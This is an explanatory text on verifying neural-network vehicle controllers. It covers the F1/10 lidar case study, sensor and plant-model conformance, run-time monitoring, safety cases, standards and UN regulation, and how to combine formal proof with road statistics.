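Engineers often train and verify a network with 32-bit numbers, then quantise it for the vehicle's computer, storing each weight with fewer digits, for example as one of 256 levels. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.0078 apart, and rounding changes a weight by up to 0.0039. A neuron with 20 inputs between −1 and 1 can be off by 0.078, and later layers can enlarge the error. By the estimate in the previous section, the corridor car can tolerate steering errors of a few hundredths at most.

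The simplest remedy is to verify the network with its rounded weights, which the tool can analyse like any others. If the on-board computer also rounds the values passed between layers, the tool must allow for an error of up to half a rounding step at each layer. Alternatively, engineers can rerun the original proof with a margin on the commands, as in the previous section.

A compiler may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. With 32-bit numbers, each operation is off by at most about six parts in 100 million, so a small margin usually covers the difference. Programming mistakes are a greater danger, such as an on-board program that gives the heading in degrees to a network trained on radians. Running the verified and on-board versions on the same inputs will usually expose these mistakes.

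### What happened to a verified racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural-network controllers for the F1/10, a racing car one tenth of full size, and then drove the car with them. It runs through hallways with right-angle turns. The network's only input comes from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. With constant throttle, the plant model is:

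ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v),  θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here δ is the steering angle, which the network can set to at most 15 degrees either way. The speed v settles at 2.4 metres per second, and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. The fuller model also has a slip angle, which Ivanov and colleagues set to zero because most verification tools couldn't handle its formula. This makes little difference because the simplified equations describe the middle of the rear axle instead of the car's centre, which is 0.225 metres further forward.

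The lidar model computes each reading from the car's position and the walls. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos φ. Readings from rays that run almost parallel to a wall are very sensitive to heading errors. With a wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 3.93 metres at 79, so an error of one degree in the heading changes it by 39 centimetres. Near a turn, a ray might hit any of several walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

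The controllers were trained with one of two reinforcement-learning methods, DDPG or TD3, and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each. A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for the verification tool, so most of the controllers received only 21. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 control steps.

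Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve 21-ray controllers, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. For the successful proofs, it cut the strip into 40 to 100 pieces, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time was spent on the network, and most of the rest on the car and its lidar. Verisig did not complete the proof for any of the four controllers with 41 or 61 rays, though it finished 98 of 100 pieces for one of them.

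Ivanov and colleagues drove each 21-ray controller ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Training method and layer size | Controllers verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
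| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

When the surfaces were covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under those conditions. The runs do suggest that the model was fairly accurate when few rays were reflected.

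With the surfaces exposed, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs and the unverified ones in 29 of 50. The training method mattered far more. Controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60. Two of the verified DDPG controllers had only two safe runs in 20 between them.

The verified controllers crashed on the real car because of lidar faults. When a ray glances off a shiny surface, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction, so the network receives a scan with part of the wall missing. The lidar model never produces such a scan, so the proofs didn't cover it. Some faults remained even when the surfaces were covered, and these also caused crashes. Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the pattern in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. One verified DDPG controller was then safe in 24% of runs, and one verified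 TD3 controller in 83%. On the real car, the same DDPG controller had been safe in none of its ten runs, and the TD3 controller in nine of ten.

Verisig had to cut the strip into pieces of 0.2 centimetres for the two verified DDPG controllers, but 0.5 centimetres was enough for the five TD3 ones. Needing smaller pieces can be a warning that a controller is more sensitive to its inputs. With only seven controllers and two training methods, this is just a hint, but recording the piece size takes no extra work.

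### Putting cameras and lidar into the proof

Explicit sensor equations work for bare hallways, and engineers can extend them with a model of the faults. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, did this with recordings from the same F1/10 experiments. They trained one network to predict which rays will be reflected from a given position, and a second to repair the scan before it reaches the controller. They then used Verisig to prove that the car gets round the turn safely when it starts from the same strip. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or nearly three years of computing if run one after another.

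The fault model is the weak point. It learned from 115 recorded drives, with none held back for testing, and it got the whole scan right 87% of the time on that same data. For one controller that had crashed in every real run, it predicted that 29% of runs would be safe. Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work. (They also describe the four controllers they reused as already verified, but Verisig had run out of time on two of them.)

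For a camera, a learned image generator, or world model, can replace the sensor equations. The generator turns the vehicle's state into an image, the controller turns the image into a command, and the verification tool bounds the possible outputs of the two networks combined. Computing these bounds for images takes a lot of computation. The generator for the taxiing aircraft produces greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, while the original camera frames were 200 × 360 in colour.

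Many generators also take random numbers as input to vary the lighting or background, and the verification tool must then cover every possible value of them. Geng, Li and colleagues removed these random inputs, so each state gives exactly one 96 × 96 pixel image. On four test problems, using a generator with random inputs made the computed range of safety margins between 1.9 and 69 times wider. Their braking car, in the driving simulator CARLA, must stop close to the vehicle in front without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computing, the tool had classified 44% of the initial set as either safe or unsafe.

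Those verdicts hold only for a car that sees generated images, as the paper points out. In the braking problem, runs with generated images differed from runs with recorded simulator images by 4.45% of the state's range on average. That average doesn't rule out a large error at the moment the car needs to brake.

The last approach leaves the images out of the proof and needs only a limit on the error in the estimated state. The difficulty is where the limit comes from. In the aircraft proof by Lin and colleagues, the limits covered 99.68% of the measured errors. If the camera delivered ten images per second and the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 images in a 20-second run stay within the limits would be

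0.9968²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

Successive images look alike, so real errors aren't independent and the true figure will differ. A single error outside the limits won't necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't cover a run that contains one.

A statistical guarantee should therefore apply to whole runs. The simplest method is conformal prediction with the correction from the previous section, applied to control steps instead of regions. For a 5% chance of failure over 70 steps, it requires at least 1,399 recorded runs, and its limits tend to be loose. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limits by letting them depend on the state, since images blur at high speed and lidar rays reflect at particular angles. The method divides the state space into regions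 with separate limits, choosing the regions to keep the limits small.

If the reachable set spans several regions, the tool has to follow a branch for each, so it merges overlapping branches. On the F1/10 car, with a conventional controller and a network that estimates the car's state from lidar, this region-based approach gave much smaller reachable sets than limits that depend only on time.

All these methods follow every start in the sets they verify, but they differ in how firmly the model is tied to the real sensor:

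| Work | What stands for the sensor | Link to the real sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | Lidar equations | Assumes no reflected rays, which failed in the hallway |
| Waite and colleagues | Lidar equations and a learned fault model | No separate test data |
| Geng, Li and colleagues | Image generator | Measured average errors, with no limit on the largest |
| Lin and colleagues | Fixed limits on state error | Covers a chosen share of test images |
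| Geng, Waite and colleagues | Limits that vary with the state | Holds with a chosen probability for a random run |

Only the last row gives a probability for a whole run on the real system, and that probability applies only to runs that resemble the recorded ones. Runs in a new building or in rain require new data.

### Testing the plant model against recorded drives

Engineers can test a plant model, disturbances included, by comparing it with real drives:

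1. Record a drive, with its starting state, its commands and a measurement at every time step.
2. Give the model the same start and commands, and compute its reachable set at each step for all disturbances in W.
3. Check that every measurement lies inside the set for its step.

A model is called reachset-conformant if its reachable sets contain the measurements from every possible drive, and safety results then carry over to the vehicle. If a measurement falls outside these sets, the disturbance set W is too small or the equations are wrong. Lützow and colleagues use an optimisation program to find disturbances that cover all the recorded runs while keeping the reachable sets small. For the brake, they fitted W to six of the eight tests, and the resulting sets also contained the two they had held back.

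Passing a conformance test is evidence, not proof, because the vehicle may do something on its next drive that it didn't do on any recorded one. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but can't prove it in general. A pass is also less useful when the model's reachable sets are wide, since a model with enormous disturbances passes every test but can't be used to prove anything.

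The brake study gives a formula for how much confidence the data supports. If p is the number of quantities fitted to m recorded runs, the expected chance that a new run stays inside the sets throughout is at least

1 − p / (m + 1)

With six fitted quantities, six runs give a guarantee of only 14%. A 95% guarantee takes 119 runs, and a 99% guarantee takes 599. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that their eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee.

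The new run must also be of the same kind as the recorded ones. Every brake test started at 100 kilometres per hour and used the same pressure command, so the result wouldn't extend to gentle braking in traffic. Similarly, drives recorded with the original network contain that network's commands. A distilled network may steer differently or take the car closer to an obstacle, so engineers who switch to one should record new drives with the distilled network.

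They also need new data when the vehicle changes. After a software update or new brake pads, they can widen W by judgement and rerun the proof straight away, but they regain the statistical guarantee only when they have enough new measurements.

The test suits some requirements better than others. A real car can pass it without being in the target at any reading, even if every run of the model is in the target at some reading. Suppose the model allows fast cars, which are in the target at the first reading and past it at the second, and slow cars, which are short of it at the first and in it at the second. A real car that is short of the target at the first reading and past it at the second lies in the reachable set both times without being in the target at either reading.

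Reachset conformance is enough for avoiding obstacles and for the common-time version of reaching the target. The own-time version needs trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each recorded run as a whole. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show how to fit disturbances for either kind of conformance.

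### Monitoring the assumptions while driving

A run-time monitor is a program on the vehicle that checks whether the proof's assumptions still hold. When the network takes over, it can check that the estimated state is inside the initial set, with a margin for localisation error. During the drive, it can time each command and check that other vehicles stay within their predicted avoid sets. It can also compare each movement with the plant model. Let E be the set of permitted estimation errors, which we take to be the same in both directions, and write next(S) for every state the model can reach in one control step from a set S. The monitor raises an alarm if the new estimate lies outside

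next(x̂ₖ ⊕ E) ⊕ E

where x̂ₖ is the previous estimate and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. An alarm proves that some assumption has failed. Silence doesn't prove that they all hold, because a small violation can hide inside the margins.

Perception errors are the hardest to detect, because the monitor has no direct access to the true state either. It needs a second source of information, such as wheel sensors or a map. In the F1/10's hallway, a map and a rough position would be enough to detect a ray that reads 5 metres where the wall is 1 metre away.

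The alarm also has to come early enough. An F1/10 car heading straight for a wall at 2.4 metres per second travels 24 centimetres between readings, and the verified clearance was only 30 centimetres. Waiting for a second bad scan before reacting would use up most of that clearance, but reacting to every bad scan may stop the car constantly. With limits that cover 99.68% of errors, at ten images per second, an error would exceed them about every 31 seconds, usually without consequence. Any fallback, such as emergency braking, needs its own proof from every state in which the alarm can occur.

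Sometimes the vehicle can act before an assumption fails. Lin and colleagues studied a rover whose position error grows until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error but uses energy. For each state, they computed how long the rover can drive without lights before it might enter a region where even perfect position estimates would not keep it safe. The rover switches its lights on just before that time runs out. When it started from points where the worst permitted errors would otherwise have made it crash, it stayed safe and still drove much of the way in the dark.

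## What must a safety case add to the proof?

A reachability run proves that a model, made up of one set of equations and one neural-network controller, meets one written requirement. A safety case must show that this result also holds for a real car in a real corridor. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a notice from a US standards body, ties a safety case to a particular use in a specified environment, so a case for an empty corridor doesn't cover a crowded one.

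### Claims, argument, evidence and challenge

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network in the car is the one the tool verified". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, which here could be a log showing that the two network files have the same fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because two different files almost never have the same fingerprint.

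A challenge is a reason the claim might still be false. For example, the car might load an older file when it restarts. The engineers can answer with more evidence, such as a fingerprint check at every start-up, or they can weaken the claim.

Large claims rest on smaller ones, so reviewers can work from the bottom up. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes judging each claim partly by its procedural support, meaning whether the maker has set a proper process for establishing it. A reviewer also needs to know whether anyone followed the process. For example, a rule that engineers must compare fingerprints gives little support to a claim if nobody logged the comparisons.

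The challenges should also come from someone independent. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned regulators that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". For the corridor car, the reviewer should be someone who did not choose the initial set, train the network or tune the tool. People who did that work have spent weeks trying to get the verdict *verified*, and have little reason to keep looking for problems once they have it.

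Problems can also arise when one company's work depends on another's. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, points out that no single organisation is responsible for assuring that all the parts work together to avoid harm. A supplier might verify a steering network on the assumption that the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, while the vehicle's maker fits brakes that take 0.14. Each company could do its own work correctly and the assumption would still be false. The safety case has to list the assumption and name someone to check it.

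### What do the standards require?

Two standards for ordinary vehicles cover part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor wire. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs when nothing is broken, such as a crash after a working lidar misses a shiny wall. It requires makers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) finds these two standards insufficient for vehicles at the higher levels of automation and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

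UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Since the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), it has required a safety case built from claims and has given long lists of topics as prompts. The maker chooses the methods but must defend them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, testing and operation of a whole automated driving system. It describes the safety case and sets requirements for deciding how much risk is acceptable. One of its example solutions is to validate a vehicle by computing collision rates. The final draft exempted systems already in use or under development before publication, so vehicles on the road today may be exempt.

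ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the closest match for the network itself. It deals with artificial intelligence in vehicles and has chapters on assurance arguments, safety analysis and confidence in software tools. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO notes that it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

None of these standards requires formal proof, as far as their published scopes and contents show. The main chapters of ISO/PAS 8800 have headings for component testing and for virtual and physical testing, but none for proof.

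The University of York's guidance discusses proof most directly. University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* provides patterns for the safety case of a whole autonomous system. The university's companion method for machine-learned components requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, which can be testing, formal proof or both. Engineers who choose proof must justify three further points:

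- The formal property captures the safety requirement it came from.
- The formal model represents how the trained network behaves.
- The assumptions about the system and its surroundings are valid.

The same method requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, explain that learned systems need special care because formal methods traditionally rely on a system's design to determine what it does, but the design of a learning system determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. A proof for the corridor car therefore has to start from the finished weights rather than the training program's source code.

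### Where do the regulations stand?

The United Nations forum's vote in June 2026 produced two texts because its members belong to two agreements. One of the texts, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States. Each country decides how to take the text into its own law. A country can also decline if it gives written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency.

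Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to Sidley, the draft global regulation set no numerical performance limits, required no particular technology and expected makers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. A formal proof is thus neither required nor excluded. UN News (2026) reports that makers must also show that their test environments, including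 virtual testing tools, are credible. An authority could reasonably ask for the same evidence about a verification tool.

GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks these negotiations, lists a November 2026 guidance document on the structure of the safety case and the evidence for it. It also lists a Japanese proposal to consider whether end-to-end systems, in which a single model does the whole driving task, need their own requirements. Japan's concerns include the difficulty of understanding why such a model made a decision and of reproducing its behaviour after an accident.

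National rules differ:

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Makers of fully automated vehicles must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks |
| China | A national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions |
| United States | No federal rule requires a safety case, and makers certify their own vehicles |

The European requirement comes from the European Commission's type-approval rule, which supplements performance tests with the manufacturer's documents. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, has listed the safety case as a possible chapter, and is taking comments until July 2027. In the United Kingdom, *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) expects the UN rules to help make automated vehicles possible.

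### A worked argument for the corridor car

Suppose a team builds a real version of the corridor car and wants to argue for this top claim:

*From any permitted start, in the mapped corridor, on a dry floor and with nobody else present, the car reaches the target region within 40 control steps without touching a wall or the obstacle.*

The claim rests on nine smaller ones. The reachability run supports only the one in the first row.

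| Claim | Evidence | A challenge to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of the model from the initial set reaches the target and stays out of the avoid set | The reachability run, with the verdict *verified* | Did the run use the intended sets and network? |
| The specification captures the hazard | A hazard analysis and a survey of the corridor, with obstacles enlarged to allow for the car's body | A door opens into the corridor |
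| The car starts inside the initial set | A check before the network takes over, with measured position errors | The position estimate is wrong |
| The model encloses the real car | Recorded drives that stay inside the predicted sets | Worn tyres slide further than new ones |
| The installed network is the verified one | Matching fingerprints and matching outputs on test inputs | The on-board computer rounds the weights |
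| The tool is sound | A review of its rounding and an independent check of its results | Both programs contain the same mistake |
| The covered starts suffice | Records of where the car needs to start and a map of the verified boxes | Most drives begin outside the boxes |
| The car is safe after the time limit | A second proof, starting from the target region | The car arrives pointing at a wall |
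| The car detects broken assumptions and handles them | Tests with deliberate faults and a proof for the fallback | The alarm comes too late to stop |

The argument has to show how these claims lead to the top-level claim. The car starts inside the initial set and runs the verified network, and the model allows for everything the car can do, so the real drive matches one of the runs the tool covered. If the tool is sound, all those runs reach the target and stay out of the avoid set. If the avoid set covers every place where the car would touch something, the car doesn't collide.

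The last three claims in the table extend this argument. The first is that enough starts are covered. Otherwise, the top claim could be true but of little use, because the network would seldom be allowed to drive. The other two deal with what happens after the 40 steps end or when the stated conditions no longer hold.

The published test provides evidence for the first row and little else, which is reasonable for a test of a verification method. Filling some of the missing rows would require changing the car, because it can't stop in the target or brake when a monitor raises an alarm. A real version would need brakes, a plant model that includes them, and proofs for both the final stop and the emergency stop.

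Doubts about the claims add up. If each of the nine has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 9%. Suppose the team spends another month on the proof and cuts the doubt about the first row to one in a million. The total is still about 8%. The month would have been better spent on whichever claim was weakest, which for a small robot is more likely to be the sensors or the tyres than the reachability run. (The percentages are only illustrative. Engineers can rarely put a reliable number on a claim such as "the specification captures the hazard".)

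### How far can engineers trust the tool?

Earlier sections described several mistakes in verification tools and the papers behind them. One version of CORA computed reachable sets that did not contain every simulated run, and a published algorithm used only half the margin it needed. ISO 26262 has engineers classify a software tool by whether its errors could introduce or miss a fault, and by how likely someone is to notice those errors. A verifier that wrongly reports *verified* misses a fault, and nobody is likely to notice unless something else checks the result.

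Rounding introduces errors because computers store most decimal numbers inexactly. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 in the usual 64-bit arithmetic. A tool that accounts for this computes two results at every operation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them.

The corridor car's network is small, so the rounding error in its output is tiny. Adding 0.001 to ReachNN's error bound should more than cover it, even in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding error is a greater risk when the computed set only just misses an obstacle, or when a large network adds up thousands of terms.

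Error bounds that rely on sampling need closer inspection because they must also cover the network's behavior between samples. ReachNN's bound is valid only because it includes a Lipschitz term that does this. A program that omits the term may look more precise and will often return *verified* sooner, but its result is not a proof because it has tested the network only at the sampled points.

The Lipschitz bound has to be reliable too. It depends on the norm of each weight matrix, which programs often estimate by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. This method approaches the true norm from below, so if it stops early, the result is slightly too small and the proof is invalid. One safe alternative is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, which is never smaller than the norm but is usually larger, so it makes the sets looser.

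A reviewer can check a finished result in several ways:

- Simulate many runs and look for one that leaves the computed sets, as in the CORA example. Finding none doesn't prove that the tool is right.
- Repeat the proof with a tool that works differently. For the corridor car, Verisig returned *unknown* and analysed different networks, so it provides no second opinion. A current tool might.
- Have the first tool save its sets and error bounds, and let a small separate program check them.

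The last method works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. To enclose the car's motion, a tool may try many error intervals before one works, but the checker only confirms the final interval. At each of the 40 control steps, it confirms that the saved limits on the command are valid, that the saved flowpipe contains the motion, and that the starting set for the next step contains the end of this flowpipe. It also checks that every flowpipe segment stays outside the avoid set and that the last set lies inside the target.

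A checker like this can be much shorter than the tool, and so easier to review line by line. It should bound the network's commands by a different method, such as linear bounds instead of sampling, because a wrong Lipschitz bound would otherwise go undetected in both programs. Even a perfect checker does not verify that the specification puts the walls in the right place, so the numbers in the specification need a separate review.

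### Why retraining reopens the case

The proof applies to only one set of weights. If the team distils the original network again with the same settings, the new student may have the same Lipschitz bound and average imitation error, yet steer the vehicle closer to the obstacle. The new student needs its own proof, or a proved limit on how far it differs from the verified student.

Other changes affect other parts of the argument:

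| Change | Claims to re-examine |
|---|---|
| Retraining or distilling again | The reachability run, the installed network, the recorded drives, and safety after the time limit |
| A new on-board computer | The installed network, and the timing of commands in the model |
| New tyres | The model, and the reachability run if the disturbances grow |
| A cabinet placed in the corridor | The specification and the reachability run |
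| A bug fix in the verification tool | The tool's soundness, and every result the bug could have affected |

Rerunning the proof often takes less effort than new drives with the real car, which require people and floor space. The successful verification run for the corridor took 78 minutes, so a team could repeat it every time it retrains the network. If the verifier returns *unknown* for a retrained network, as it might, the old network should stay in the car until the team has settled the question.

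The team can store a fingerprint of the network's weights with the proof and program the car to start only if its weights file matches. They can also record which files and measurements each claim depends on, so that a change automatically flags the claims it affects. ISO's document on artificial intelligence has headings for retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval, and for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. ISO's document on automated driving has a heading for managing changes once vehicles are on the road.

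### The argument for worst-case proof

Supporters of proof can point to failures that are too rare for testing to find but common enough to hurt people. Suppose a shuttle's steering network fails from a few unusual starting states, on average once in ten million stops. A million random simulations would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each make 50 stops a day would encounter it about once every 200 days. An attempt to prove safety for all the starting states would either rule out the fault before the shuttles carry passengers or fail and prompt the team to look for the cause. Random testing had this problem with Bak and Tran's aircraft system, where most batches of simulations missed the collisions between vertically closing aircraft.

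A proof can also be obtained without putting anyone at risk, and it doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs. A failure rate measured in testing applies only to the mix of situations tested. If the shuttle moves to a route where it regularly enters its stop at an angle that used to be rare, the old failure rate no longer applies, but a proof that covers that angle still holds, provided its other assumptions do.

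### The argument for scenario tests and road statistics

Those who favour testing can reply that most of the risk lies outside the proof. The F1/10 racing cars are evidence for this, because verified controllers crashed when the lidar had faults that the model left out. Driving the car down the real hallway ten times would have taught someone more about its safety there than the proof could.

Scenario tests exercise the whole vehicle, including its cameras, software, brakes and tyres, in situations that engineers consider dangerous, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Road statistics also include causes of harm that nobody thought to test. They measure how often people get hurt, which is what the public wants to know. The draft UN regulation compares an automated system with a "competent and careful human driver", and that comparison requires rates of harm.

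Measuring a fleet's death rate takes a lot of driving. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. By the rule used earlier for simulations, a fleet would need 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per 100 million. At 200 million miles, a total that Waymo has passed, a record with no deaths would show only that the rate is below 1.5 per 100 million. Injuries and minor collisions are far more common, so a fleet can measure their rates much sooner. The miles also come from many software versions, and safety assessors must judge how far those driven by older versions count as evidence about the current one.

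Near misses can help because they happen more often than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832). Both measures are useful warning signs, but neither can replace a count of actual harm.

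Calculating any of these rates also requires a record of how far the vehicles drove. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven under automation to be reported along with the crashes, since ten crashes in a million miles is 100 times the rate of ten in a hundred million. It also asks that reports state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was helping.

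### Using both kinds of evidence

The two arguments mostly concern different parts of the risk, so a safety case can use proof for one part and statistics for the other. If the proof is correct, a collision can happen only when one of its assumptions fails. Therefore:

P(collision) ≤ P(an assumption fails) × P(collision, given that an assumption has failed)

The team can estimate both factors on the right statistically. Suppose it wants to show that the corridor car collides in at most one drive in 200,000. Without the proof, it would need about 460,000 collision-free drives to be 90% confident.

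The proof lets the team estimate separately how often its assumptions fail and how often such a failure leads to a collision. If 6,000 recorded drives contain no broken assumption, the team can be 95% confident that assumptions fail in at most one drive in 2,000. The team then breaks the assumptions on purpose, for example by fixing shiny panels to the walls, and checks whether the car stops safely. If the car does so in all of 300 tests, the team can be 95% confident that at most one assumption failure in 100 leads to a collision. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one collision in 200,000 drives. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the overall confidence is at least 90%. This takes 6,300 runs, compared with 460,000 without the proof.

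This calculation has two weak points. The recordings must reveal every broken assumption, including errors the car's own sensors can't detect, so the team needs an outside measurement, such as ceiling cameras. The deliberate failures must also resemble the real ones. If wet floors cause most real failures and the tests used only shiny panels, the second limit is invalid. The team must still count actual collisions, because that count is the only figure here that would expose a hazard missing from the whole argument.

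Proof would cover a smaller share of the safety case for a full-size vehicle. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, is supported by five others: that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A reach-avoid proof for one manoeuvre would support a small part of the "proficient" claim, and a proof for an emergency stop would support part of the "fail-safe" claim. The rest of the case needs tests, road data, audits and records of how the company works.

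Proof could do more for a separate on-board check of proposed trajectories, like Waymo's, because a checker built from explicit rules can be small enough to analyse even when the driving model isn't. A company could try to prove that trajectories that pass the check never lead to a collision with anything the sensors have reported correctly. It would then use road data to measure how often the sensors are wrong, and how often the check rejects a trajectory and leaves the vehicle stopped in traffic.
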